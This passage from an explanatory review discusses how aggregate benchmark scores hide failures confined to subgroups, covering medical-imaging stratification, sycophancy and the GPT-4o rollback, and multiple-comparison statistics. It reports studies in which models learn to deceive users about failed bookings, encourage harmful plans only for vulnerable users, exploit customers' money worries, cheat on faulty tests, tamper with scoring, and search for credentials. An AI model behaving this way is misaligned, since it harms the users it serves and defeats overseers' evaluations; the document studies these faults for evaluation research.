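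Training is therefore unlikely to reinforce an isolated mistake on a question it visits once. It is more likely to reinforce mistakes on questions it revisits many times, and mistakes that recur across many questions. Suppose a model treats a 20% price rise followed by a 20% fall as no change. Its majority answer will be wrong on almost every question of this type, and all those wrong labels will push it towards the same mistaken method. A bigger batch won't help, because it will contain proportionally more wrong labels.

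Wilson and colleagues predict that self-generated labels are most likely to fail on widely shared misconceptions. Their shared-rule experiment did not test this directly, since it flipped rewards based on length rather than using real misconceptions, but the prediction follows directly from the mechanism they measured. To test it, researchers would need to group questions by the mistake each is likely to prompt, then compare how often the model makes that mistake before and after training.

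The same reasoning applies beyond majority voting to any reward that favours one kind of response on every question. For a general-purpose reward model, the estimated alignment on mathematics problems was 0.98. The deviation is small but systematic, so larger batches don't remove it. If a reward model scores agreement with the user slightly too highly, it presumably does so across many conversations, and those errors would add up in the same way.

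## Failures confined to certain users, cases or conditions

A model that mishandles successive price changes fails the people who ask about them and hardly anyone else. Many faults appear often with one kind of user, case or situation and seldom with others, so their effect on the average score depends on the share of test items of that kind. Researchers in medical imaging named this problem, and some of the clearest examples come from their field because a radiologist can go back and check what each image contains.

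### Hidden stratification in medical images

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term *hidden stratification* for data containing unrecognised subsets of cases on which a model may perform differently. Their main example is a model that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

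The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87. But 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition and that shows up clearly on an X-ray. The AUC was 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. The overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The model did much worse on untreated patients, whose lives may be in danger.

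Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such subsets. In *schema completion*, experts list the important subsets in advance and label the test cases accordingly. A radiologist did this for 643 hip fractures. The model found 98.1% of them overall, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones, which are in the neck of the thigh bone. This method misses any subset the experts forget to list.

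In *error auditing*, an expert looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. A radiologist discovered the chest-drain problem by noticing how many of the missed cases had no drain. An audit doesn't need a list of subsets, but it depends on the auditor noticing the pattern, and a rare subset may produce too few errors for a pattern to be visible.

In *algorithmic measurement*, a program does the search by grouping similar cases and comparing their error rates. Among the pneumothorax images, 84% of those in a low-error group had a drain, against 17% in a high-error group, so the program had roughly reproduced the radiologist's finding. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the same program failed to separate the subsets that a radiologist had labelled.

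Across the datasets, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. Some gaps matter less, such as the one in the bone and joint model, which had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The original labels had identified only 60% of those cases, and doctors rarely treat the disease as an urgent or unexpected finding.

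### Searching for subgroups that nobody labelled

Later research has concentrated on automatic searches. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, sorted medical images into 15 groups using the tested model's predictions and a separate image model's representation of the images' general appearance. They did not use the correct diagnoses or any information about the patients.

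They first tested whether the search could find a planted fault. They added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and some bright lines, and made both more common on images of diseased patients. The search found groups on which the model's accuracy matched its accuracy on the true combinations of marks. An analysis that accounted for only one mark missed the largest accuracy gaps.

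In real chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart, the search repeatedly found groups of images on which the model was less than 60% accurate, although it was near 90% on most groups. Sorting by recorded attributes such as age and sex did not reveal any group with accuracy that low. Among images of skin lesions, the search found 738 on which the model was 5% accurate. Since 721 of these lesions were benign, nearly all the errors must have been false alarms for cancer.

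The group's follow-up, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), looked more closely at the chest X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups and from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded attributes. In the worst group, the model called nearly every image positive, and about 61% of them did show an enlarged heart. This result calls for caution because the group looks more like a set of images that the model flags than a type of patient, which is likely when the search sorts partly by the model's own predictions.

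Other groups seem more useful. In one that contained many men with a high body mass index, the model found only 10% of the enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall. The model also had low accuracy on a group that included many patients with pacemakers. When Bissoto and colleagues retrained it to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy on pacemaker images rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, though with only 200 such images the gain could be due to chance. Several groups remain unexplained. For example, the share of enlarged hearts that the model found differed by 24 percentage points between two groups with similar recorded characteristics.

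These searches are therefore good at pointing to places where a model does badly, but real data include no record of which groups are genuine. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues warn in *CB-SLICE* (2026) that some discovered groups reflect noise rather than a systematic fault. They add that explanations written by a separate language model can misidentify the cause, because that model has no access to how the tested model reached its answer. Also, not every group corresponds to a separate fault. In an experiment in *HiBug2* (2025), fixing one group of errors also improved performance on groups that overlapped with it.

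### Training that targets a few users

In the X-ray examples, the subgroups existed in the data before training. A language model can also learn to single out some of its users. An early demonstration, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), used simulated users and a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The model replied to a user's message, and a second language model, playing the user, rated the reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both and repeated the cycle until average satisfaction stopped rising.

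They built four settings, and in the first experiments every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Within a few cycles the model learned to give it to them:

- In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged drinking, theft and violence.
- As a booking assistant whose booking tool always failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded.
- When users asked whether to try something risky, it left out the drawbacks.
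- On political questions, it agreed with even the most extreme views.

Not all real people in distress would reward harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues changed the therapy setting. In the new version, most users were independent-minded and rated replies sensibly. The rest were gullible or over-reliant on the chatbot, and rewarded it for validating harmful plans. The model could read a short profile of each user, including character traits. Even when only 2% of users were in this vulnerable group, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Testing on a random sample of users would have shown good behaviour in about 98% of conversations.

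In a related version with 10% vulnerable users, the researchers compared the model's replies to the same message under two user profiles. The message came from a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days and wondered whether a small dose would get him through his shifts. The model told him to take the dose when his profile described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but urged him not to when the profile described him as open to other ways of handling stress.

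In another version, the profiles did not mention gullibility and differed only in favourite colour, which was red for the vulnerable half of users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first in the earlier version. An evaluator listing plausible risk groups in advance would be unlikely to include users whose favourite colour is red.

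#### Benchmarks that did not change

The researchers then ran two public sycophancy tests and a toxicity test. One sycophancy test adds a user's guess to 1,070 quiz questions. The other asks for feedback on 210 poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, and includes remarks such as the user saying they like the work. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the starting model.

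One likely reason the tests missed the behaviour is that they contained nothing resembling the profiles and pleas that set it off. But this can't be the only reason, because the scores often stayed the same even when every user in training had rewarded harmful replies. A model can learn to endorse someone's plan to steal medicine without becoming more likely to accept a wrong quiz answer.

Adding ordinary safety data to the training made the test scores more misleading. Even when such data made up 75% of the mix, the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly decreased, but the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

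Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training worked somewhat better. This reduced the harm in some settings, but the booking assistant learned harmful behavior that the filter missed. It stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

The experiment demonstrates that feedback from a small minority can produce a targeted fault, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in practice. No real users took part, and the simulated ones followed instructions about whom to reward. Some details are artificial, such as a booking tool that never works. The effect did occur in more than one model, however, since problematic behaviour also rose significantly in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

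### Sales pressure on vulnerable customers

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar fault in newer models, but one prompted by the operator's instructions rather than by further training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, they tested 15 models as customer-service assistants whose instructions contained a hidden business goal, to see whether the models would exploit a customer's stated vulnerability to pursue it. They call this *vulnerability-targeted manipulation*.

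The researchers wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each. In one, a customer must choose between a $150 travel voucher and a $420 refund. They first asked each model for its recommendation 20 times without giving it a goal. If the recommendations clearly favoured one option, they made the other the operator's goal. When that goal was the voucher, a model that steered the customer towards it went against its own earlier advice.

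Each customer message came in two versions that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." Two language models judged whether a reply used that sentence as a reason or as pressure to accept the goal. The researchers then calculated

targeting = (rise in exploitation when money is tight) − (rise in exploitation when money is not an issue)

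where each rise is the difference between replies with and without the business goal. The subtraction removes pressure that the assistant would put on any customer.

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's goal, and 12 used distress or money worries to do so. The targeting effects, in percentage points, depended heavily on what the customer disclosed:

| Customer's situation | Nine open models | Six GPT and Gemini models |
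|---|---|---|
| Distress | +6.7 | +8.7 |
| Money worries | +10.4 | +9.0 |
| Little knowledge of the subject | −3.4 | −6.8 |
| Nobody to ask for advice | 0.0 | −0.6 |

The open models' targeting effect averages 3.4 points over the four situations, a third of the effect on people short of money. Averaging over models hides even larger differences. For money worries, the newest Gemini model in the study had a targeting effect of 21.6 points, while GPT-5.4-mini had one of −6.7 points, so it was less likely to exploit customers who were short of money. It told one such customer not to pay for the seat selection it had been instructed to sell. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies under any wording of the instruction, while the older GPT-4.1-mini pushed it in 66.9% of replies under the plainest wording.

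The low rates show that a model can help businesses without having this fault, or at least that developers can make the fault rare in this test. The test used single exchanges in English about invented choices, and the researchers did not measure whether customers would follow the advice. The two judging models agreed less about exploitation than about whether a reply pushed the goal, although the verdicts they shared closely matched those of two human annotators.

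Jiang and colleagues also trained classifiers to spot exploitative replies. On replies from the open models, the classifier missed 15% to 29% of the exploitative ones when the customer was vulnerable, and 8% to 16% when the customer was not. Replies to vulnerable customers often mention their situation sympathetically, which may make exploitation harder to distinguish. An average accuracy would hide the classifier's worse performance for vulnerable customers, the people it is supposed to protect.

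### Agents that see a teammate cheat

The same model can behave well or badly depending on what it has just seen. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The agents were instructed not to write code specially to pass that test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified.

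When agents worked alone, 7% broke the rule. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Those cheats came from live teammates, so part of the gap could arise because some problems are easier to cheat on. A later experiment avoided this by planting the cheats in the record:

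| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first figure for gpt-5.6-luna is far above the 7% for agents working alone. Most of the difference probably comes from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

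Rejecting cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. This suggests that cheats spread partly because they show other agents a method that works, and not only because agents take acceptance as permission.

The behaviour also depended on the problem. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. The difference nearly vanished when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

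A developer who tests one agent at a time might correctly report that cheating is fairly rare in that condition, but the figure would be badly wrong for the same model in a team. The size of the error in practice is uncertain, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming tasks with a faulty test.

### Small samples and false alarms

The obvious remedy is to score subgroups separately, but a subgroup usually has far fewer cases than the whole test. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 1,000 conversations will include about 20 with vulnerable users. The 90.0% detection rate for subtle hip fractures is based on only 38 cases. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 96%, so the true rate could be close to the overall rate or much worse.

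*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) used data on more than 250,000 critical-care admissions to look for groups of patients about whom two models disagreed, even though the models performed similarly overall. The result was statistically clear for a broad group of heart patients. A smaller group, defined by both age and heart disease, also had a high estimate, but it was too uncertain for the group to count as a priority. The paper concludes that subgroup reports should state their uncertainty and statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size.

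Testing many subgroups creates the opposite risk, that of finding faults that don't exist. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If a researcher tests 20 harmless subgroups and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The lowest-scoring group will also look worse than it is. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on every one of 20 subgroups, each with 50 cases. By chance alone, the lowest score among them will average about 81%. Someone who reports only that group will seem to have found a nine-point weakness.

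A real difference between groups can also have a different cause from the one it suggests. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, found significant differences in a skin-cancer model's accuracy between groups of patients, but none in AUC. The accuracy gaps seemed to come mainly from how common cancer was in each group. A chest X-ray model wrongly classed sick patients as healthy more often in some racial groups than in others, although the AUC was again similar. The single cut-off for calling an image healthy suited some groups better than others. That gap can still harm patients, but adjusting the cut-off might fix it, whereas a model that can't recognise the disease needs better training.

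### Choosing subgroups in advance and confirming on new data

Researchers can guard against false alarms by choosing the subgroups before seeing any results. In a preregistered analysis, they write down in advance which groups they will compare, what counts as the fault, how many cases they will collect and which statistical test they will use. Otherwise they can look through the results, pick the most striking group and present it as if they had suspected it all along. Sutariya and Petersen call this hypothesising after the results are known and count it as a common malpractice.

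Vaid preregistered all 17 experiments. Each protocol fixed the design, sample size, main outcome, comparisons and analysis code, and gave a predicted range for each result. Vaid planned the pooled analysis of all 17 only afterwards, and so treats the tests within each experiment as the confirmatory evidence.

Preregistration limits the number of comparisons but doesn't remove the need to correct for them. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 20 subgroups, each p-value must be 0.25% or lower, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or below, even if the groups overlap. *Holm's method*, which both Vaid and Sutariya and Petersen use, gives the same guarantee and finds more real differences. It sorts the results from strongest to weakest, divides 5% by the number of tests remaining at each step, and stops at the first result that misses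 its threshold.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, and so accepts a few mistakes in a long list. Suppose that tests on four subgroups give these p-values, where a smaller value means stronger evidence of a difference:

| Subgroup | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | reported | reported | reported |
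| B | 0.015 | not reported | reported | reported |
| C | 0.030 | not reported | not reported | reported |
| D | 0.200 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real faults easier to miss. Suppose a fault normally occurs in 5% of conversations but in 15% of those with one subgroup, and the test includes 50 conversations with that subgroup. A single test at the 5% level would detect the increase about 78% of the time. After a Bonferroni correction for 20 subgroups, that falls to about 33%. Missed faults matter more than false alarms to someone who wants to claim that a fault is absent. A finding of no significant difference in any subgroup is weak evidence for that claim if the test would probably have missed a threefold increase.

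A list drawn up in advance also can't contain groups that nobody has thought of, such as patients without a chest drain or users who like red. Researchers can find these by searching for groups in one set of data and then testing them on another. In a 2026 study, Bissoto and colleagues formed groups on about 22,000 X-rays, assigned a similar number of other X-rays to the same groups, and measured accuracy only on the second set. After a Bonferroni correction, 11 of the 15 groups still differed significantly in accuracy from the rest.

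Testing on new data helps distinguish a real weakness in the worst-scoring group from bad luck. In the example with 20 equally good subgroups, the one that scored 81% would average 90% on new cases, while a group with a real weakness would tend to score badly again. The new data must include enough cases from the suspect group, which for a rare group usually means collecting or writing them on purpose.

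## Records of released models

Developers have to decide whether to release a model based on what their tests measured. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in its tests and with the users who tried it, then withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company had measured and why it released the update.

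### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI regularly updates the models in ChatGPT by testing many small training changes separately, combining them in a single model and then testing the result. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward to reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

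Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

OpenAI checked the combined model in four ways:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
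| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testing | Long hands-on use by experienced model designers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |

None of these checks counted sycophantic replies. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the company had not told its expert testers to look for it. Its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the release process.

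OpenAI had to weigh good figures against the unease of a few testers. It released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

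Accounts of the cause differ slightly. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI later attributed the problem to training. OpenAI replaced the whole model after changing the prompt, which fits the later account better, but it has not published an experiment that separates the two causes.

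Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of measurements, and argues that AI researchers are used to trusting what they can measure over a gut feeling. The testers' gut feeling was right in this case, but OpenAI does not report how often testers have doubted updates that turned out well, so the episode doesn't show how reliable such doubts usually are.

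### Why approval could not reveal the fault

A user may give a thumbs-up because an answer is better or because it is more agreeable, and the rating is the same either way. Suppose that 90% of conversations are requests for practical help and 10% are about personal dilemmas. The approval rates below are invented:

| Version | Practical help | Personal dilemmas | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70% | 60% | 69% |
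| Update A, slightly better at everything | 73% | 63% | 72% |
| Update B, flatters people with dilemmas | 70% | 90% | 72% |

Both updates have the same overall rate. Scoring the two kinds of conversation separately would show that the personal ones had changed, but not whether the change was good. A third update that gave excellent personal advice might also reach 90%.

The A/B test had another weakness. The update had been trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI lists among the measures it uses in such tests. A rise in approval was therefore partly a sign that training had raised the ratings it was meant to raise, whatever the model had learned to do to get them.

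OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can rate a reply within seconds, long before learning whether it was wise to quit a job or confront a relative. Lambert also quotes John Schulman, a researcher who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. An outside judge has less reason to enjoy hearing that the user is right.

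Lambert raises the possibility that the update was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only in personal reflection and debate, and nothing in OpenAI's account rules this out. If that is what happened, the A/B test correctly showed an average benefit, and OpenAI's mistake was to treat that benefit as sufficient reason for release.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, personality and other behaviour as possible grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results look good. It said it would also give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users volunteer for an early trial, and publish the known limitations of each update.

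OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the company's report on how it tested the model, gave the first figures. During post-training, OpenAI scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. It then tested the models on a fixed set of messages that resembled real ones and could provoke a bad response. On this test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were less common with the standard model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

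These results are much better evidence about sycophancy than approval ratings, because OpenAI tested for sycophancy directly, including in real conversations. They support the claim that sycophancy decreased, but not that it became rare, because the card does not give the starting rate. A 69% fall would leave 6.2% of replies sycophantic if the starting rate had been 20%, but only 0.3% if it had been 1%.

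OpenAI also does not state whether the same grader scored responses in training and in testing. If the same grader was used for both, GPT-5 may have learned partly to avoid sycophancy and partly to produce sycophantic responses that the grader does not detect.

### Sycophancy at each stage of training

OpenAI's explanation fits a common view that sycophancy comes from training on human preferences. Yang and colleagues tested that view with the released checkpoints of Tülu 3, SmolLM3 and OLMo 3. The results for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, where higher figures mean more sycophancy, were:

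| Test | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding to pushback | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

On the opinion test, a score of 50% would mean the model agrees and disagrees equally often. The social test covers requests for advice, posts by people an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and statements containing questionable assumptions. It averages how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids giving direct guidance, or accepts the user's premise without challenge.

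The largest rise after fine-tuning came in the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which raised agreement with opinions by 11.7 points. During the same stage, yielding to pushback rose by 4.1 points and social sycophancy fell by 1.1. The average change across the three tests is a rise of 4.9 points, so even an average of only sycophancy scores would hide that most of the change was in agreement with opinions.

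Three models and three tests give nine comparisons between stages. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of them, by 4.2 points on average, and three of those four involved OLMo 3. In all nine, the fine-tuned checkpoint's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of the score after preference training and at least 85% of the final score. Yang and colleagues conclude that most sycophancy is present before preference training begins.

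This conclusion is well supported for the pushback and social tests. For the opinion test, the percentages understate the importance of the later stages because they include the neutral 50% as if it were sycophancy. OLMo 3's fine-tuned checkpoint had 85% of the final score (79.6 out of 93.5), but only 68% of the final excess over 50% (29.6 out of 43.5).

To find out where the sycophancy came from, Yang and colleagues compared each model's internal activity during sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. They used the difference to score the training data. Examples from fine-tuning and preference training had broadly similar scores, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model also came from fine-tuning, and datasets involving personas tended to score high.

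Some of their results suggest otherwise. In all three families, the preferred responses in the preference data scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones, so preference training did push the models toward sycophancy. The scoring method is also less convincing for OLMo 3, because artificially strengthening the sycophantic activity raised its sycophancy by only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 26.5 points for SmolLM3.

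Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently. They also point out that other language models that had been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so human preferences could have influenced the open models indirectly. The results also do not contradict OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, because OpenAI had added ratings from its own users as a new reward, a different procedure from the preference training in the three open models.

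### More correct answers and more invented ones

The system card for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI (2025) released in April 2025, contains a similar result for another fault, hallucination, in which a model states invented facts. OpenAI compared o3 with its predecessor o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, and SimpleQA, a set of 4,000 short factual questions:

| Test | Model | Correct answers | Hallucination rate |
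|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% |

On PersonQA, accuracy rose by 12 points while the hallucination rate doubled. OpenAI attributes both changes to o3 making more claims overall, and therefore more correct and more false ones, but says the cause needs more research.

The figures allow a rough check of this explanation. The two rates appear to be shares of all questions, since o3's add up to 100% on SimpleQA. If so, o1 answered 63% of the PersonQA questions and o3 answered 92%. The 29-point increase consists of 12 points of correct answers and 17 points of wrong ones. The explanation fits, but o3's additional answers were much less reliable than o1's answers. If o3 did as well as o1 on the questions that o1 answered, about 59% of its additional answers were wrong, compared with about 25%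 of o1's.

Accuracy scoring gives a wrong answer the same credit as no answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it. If each wrong answer subtracted a point instead, o1 would score 47 − 16 = 31 on PersonQA, and the newer o3 would score lower, at 59 − 33 = 26.

A slightly lower average score can also hide a large drop in a specific failure. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI reports SimpleQA results for two small reasoning models without web access. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% of questions correctly, compared with 24% for o4-mini, but its hallucination rate was 26%, compared with 75% for o4-mini.

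The o3 card also gives a small example of reward hacking concentrated in one kind of task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found reward hacking in roughly 1% of o3's attempts overall. On a task to speed up a graphics-chip program, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts (21%), for instance by altering the timer.

### What recent system cards report

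OpenAI published a sycophancy score for GPT-5, but its later *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026), *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) have none in their sections on safety, health and hallucinations. The Astra card's alignment section doesn't have one either.

All three cards report a test for emotional reliance, in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and a grader checks each reply against OpenAI's policies. Encouraging emotional reliance overlaps with sycophancy, but a model could avoid it and still praise a bad business plan.

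In the August card, whether GPT-5.6 Sol appears to have improved depends on which earlier model is the baseline. On a deliberately difficult test of conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of its replies followed the policy, compared with 96.7% for the previous ChatGPT model, the June version. The share of unsafe replies tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. The same card reports a rise from 38.4 to 54.0 on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians, but measures it against the original GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, which scored only 83.9% on the self-harm test. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore better than the May model on both tests but worse than the June version on self-harm. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model on real users, and says it will investigate the discrepancy.

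OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was flagged for misaligned behaviour less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, but more often for searching for passwords and other credentials. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with simulated tools and used a monitor to flag misaligned behaviour. Serious flags fell from 73 with Sol to 34 with Astra, and minor flags fell from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%.

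Anthropic lists sycophancy among the subjects of the alignment assessment in its card for Claude Opus 4.5. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, it describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 and reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Reporting both is useful because a model that discouraged everyone would do very well on a test for flattery.

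### Sycophancy by topic of conversation

In April 2026, Anthropic also published sycophancy rates by subject in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*. Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April and kept about 639,000 from different users. About 38,000 of these were requests for personal guidance. An automatic grader judged whether Claude had been willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoken frankly.

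Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up only 12% of the guidance conversations but a third of the sycophantic ones. The average rate for all subjects other than relationships was about 7%.

The same cases barely affect an average over all conversations. Guidance made up about 6% of the sample, so sycophantic guidance on relationships made up roughly 0.2% of conversations. Typical failures included agreeing that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, and helping users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

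Anthropic found that people push back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But if pushback adds 9 points in every domain, the extra pushback in relationship conversations would raise their sycophancy rate by only about half a point. So most of the gap in sycophancy between relationships and other subjects must have another cause, perhaps the one-sided accounts that Anthropic also mentions.

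To reduce the problem, Anthropic trained its next models on invented relationship conversations that imitated these patterns. It then tested the models by having them take over, partway through, real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. This is a demanding test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said already. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations, and it also improved across the other subjects. However, choosing conversations on which older models failed may favour a newer model, which has weak points elsewhere.

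The grader was another Claude model, and Anthropic's researchers checked only a small subset of its verdicts by hand. The rates also depend on Anthropic's definition, so they can't be compared with the scores in OpenAI's cards.

### Missing comparisons and selective publication

Successive releases differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to say what caused a fault to grow or shrink. Anthropic acknowledges that without a counterfactual it can't say how much the new training data reduced sycophancy. Similarly, to measure the effect of the thumbs ratings in the GPT-4o update, OpenAI would have had to train a second version without them and keep everything else the same. The warmth experiment included such a control.

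OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, so scores from different system cards are generally not comparable. Readers can't extend the GPT-5 sycophancy score to the 2026 models. They also can't tell whether OpenAI no longer measures sycophancy the same way or has only stopped publishing the result.

Developers also decide which failures to describe. OpenAI published its detailed account of the GPT-4o update after a public backlash, when millions of people had been able to see the fault. A fault that affected fewer users, or that users enjoyed without recognising it as a fault, might never have led to such an account. The published cases therefore show that a release can have both good scores and a serious fault, but not how often this happens.

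## Targeted tests and what a clean result shows

None of OpenAI's four checks on the GPT-4o update counted sycophantic replies. A test that counts them has to create situations in which sycophancy would appear. It can still miss sycophancy if it uses the wrong situations, an unreliable judge or too few trials.

### Building a test for sycophancy

A researcher first has to define the behaviour and its trigger narrowly enough to count. Suppose the behaviour is giving a wrong answer because the user suggested it, and the trigger is a sentence stating the user's wrong belief. The researcher writes each question in two versions that differ only in that sentence, such as "Is 91 a prime number?" with and without "I'm fairly sure it is." The models from before and after training then answer both versions under the same settings. The error rates might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

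| Model | Question only | Question and wrong belief | Effect of the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| After training | 14% | 32% | 18 points |

Errors on plain questions fell by 6 points, which would count as progress on a general benchmark. Errors when the user was mistaken rose by only 2 points, which could be dismissed as noise. But the user's belief now adds 18 points of error instead of 10. The researcher should publish all four error rates, because 6 points of that 8-point increase come from an improvement on plain questions that did not carry over to questions from mistaken users.

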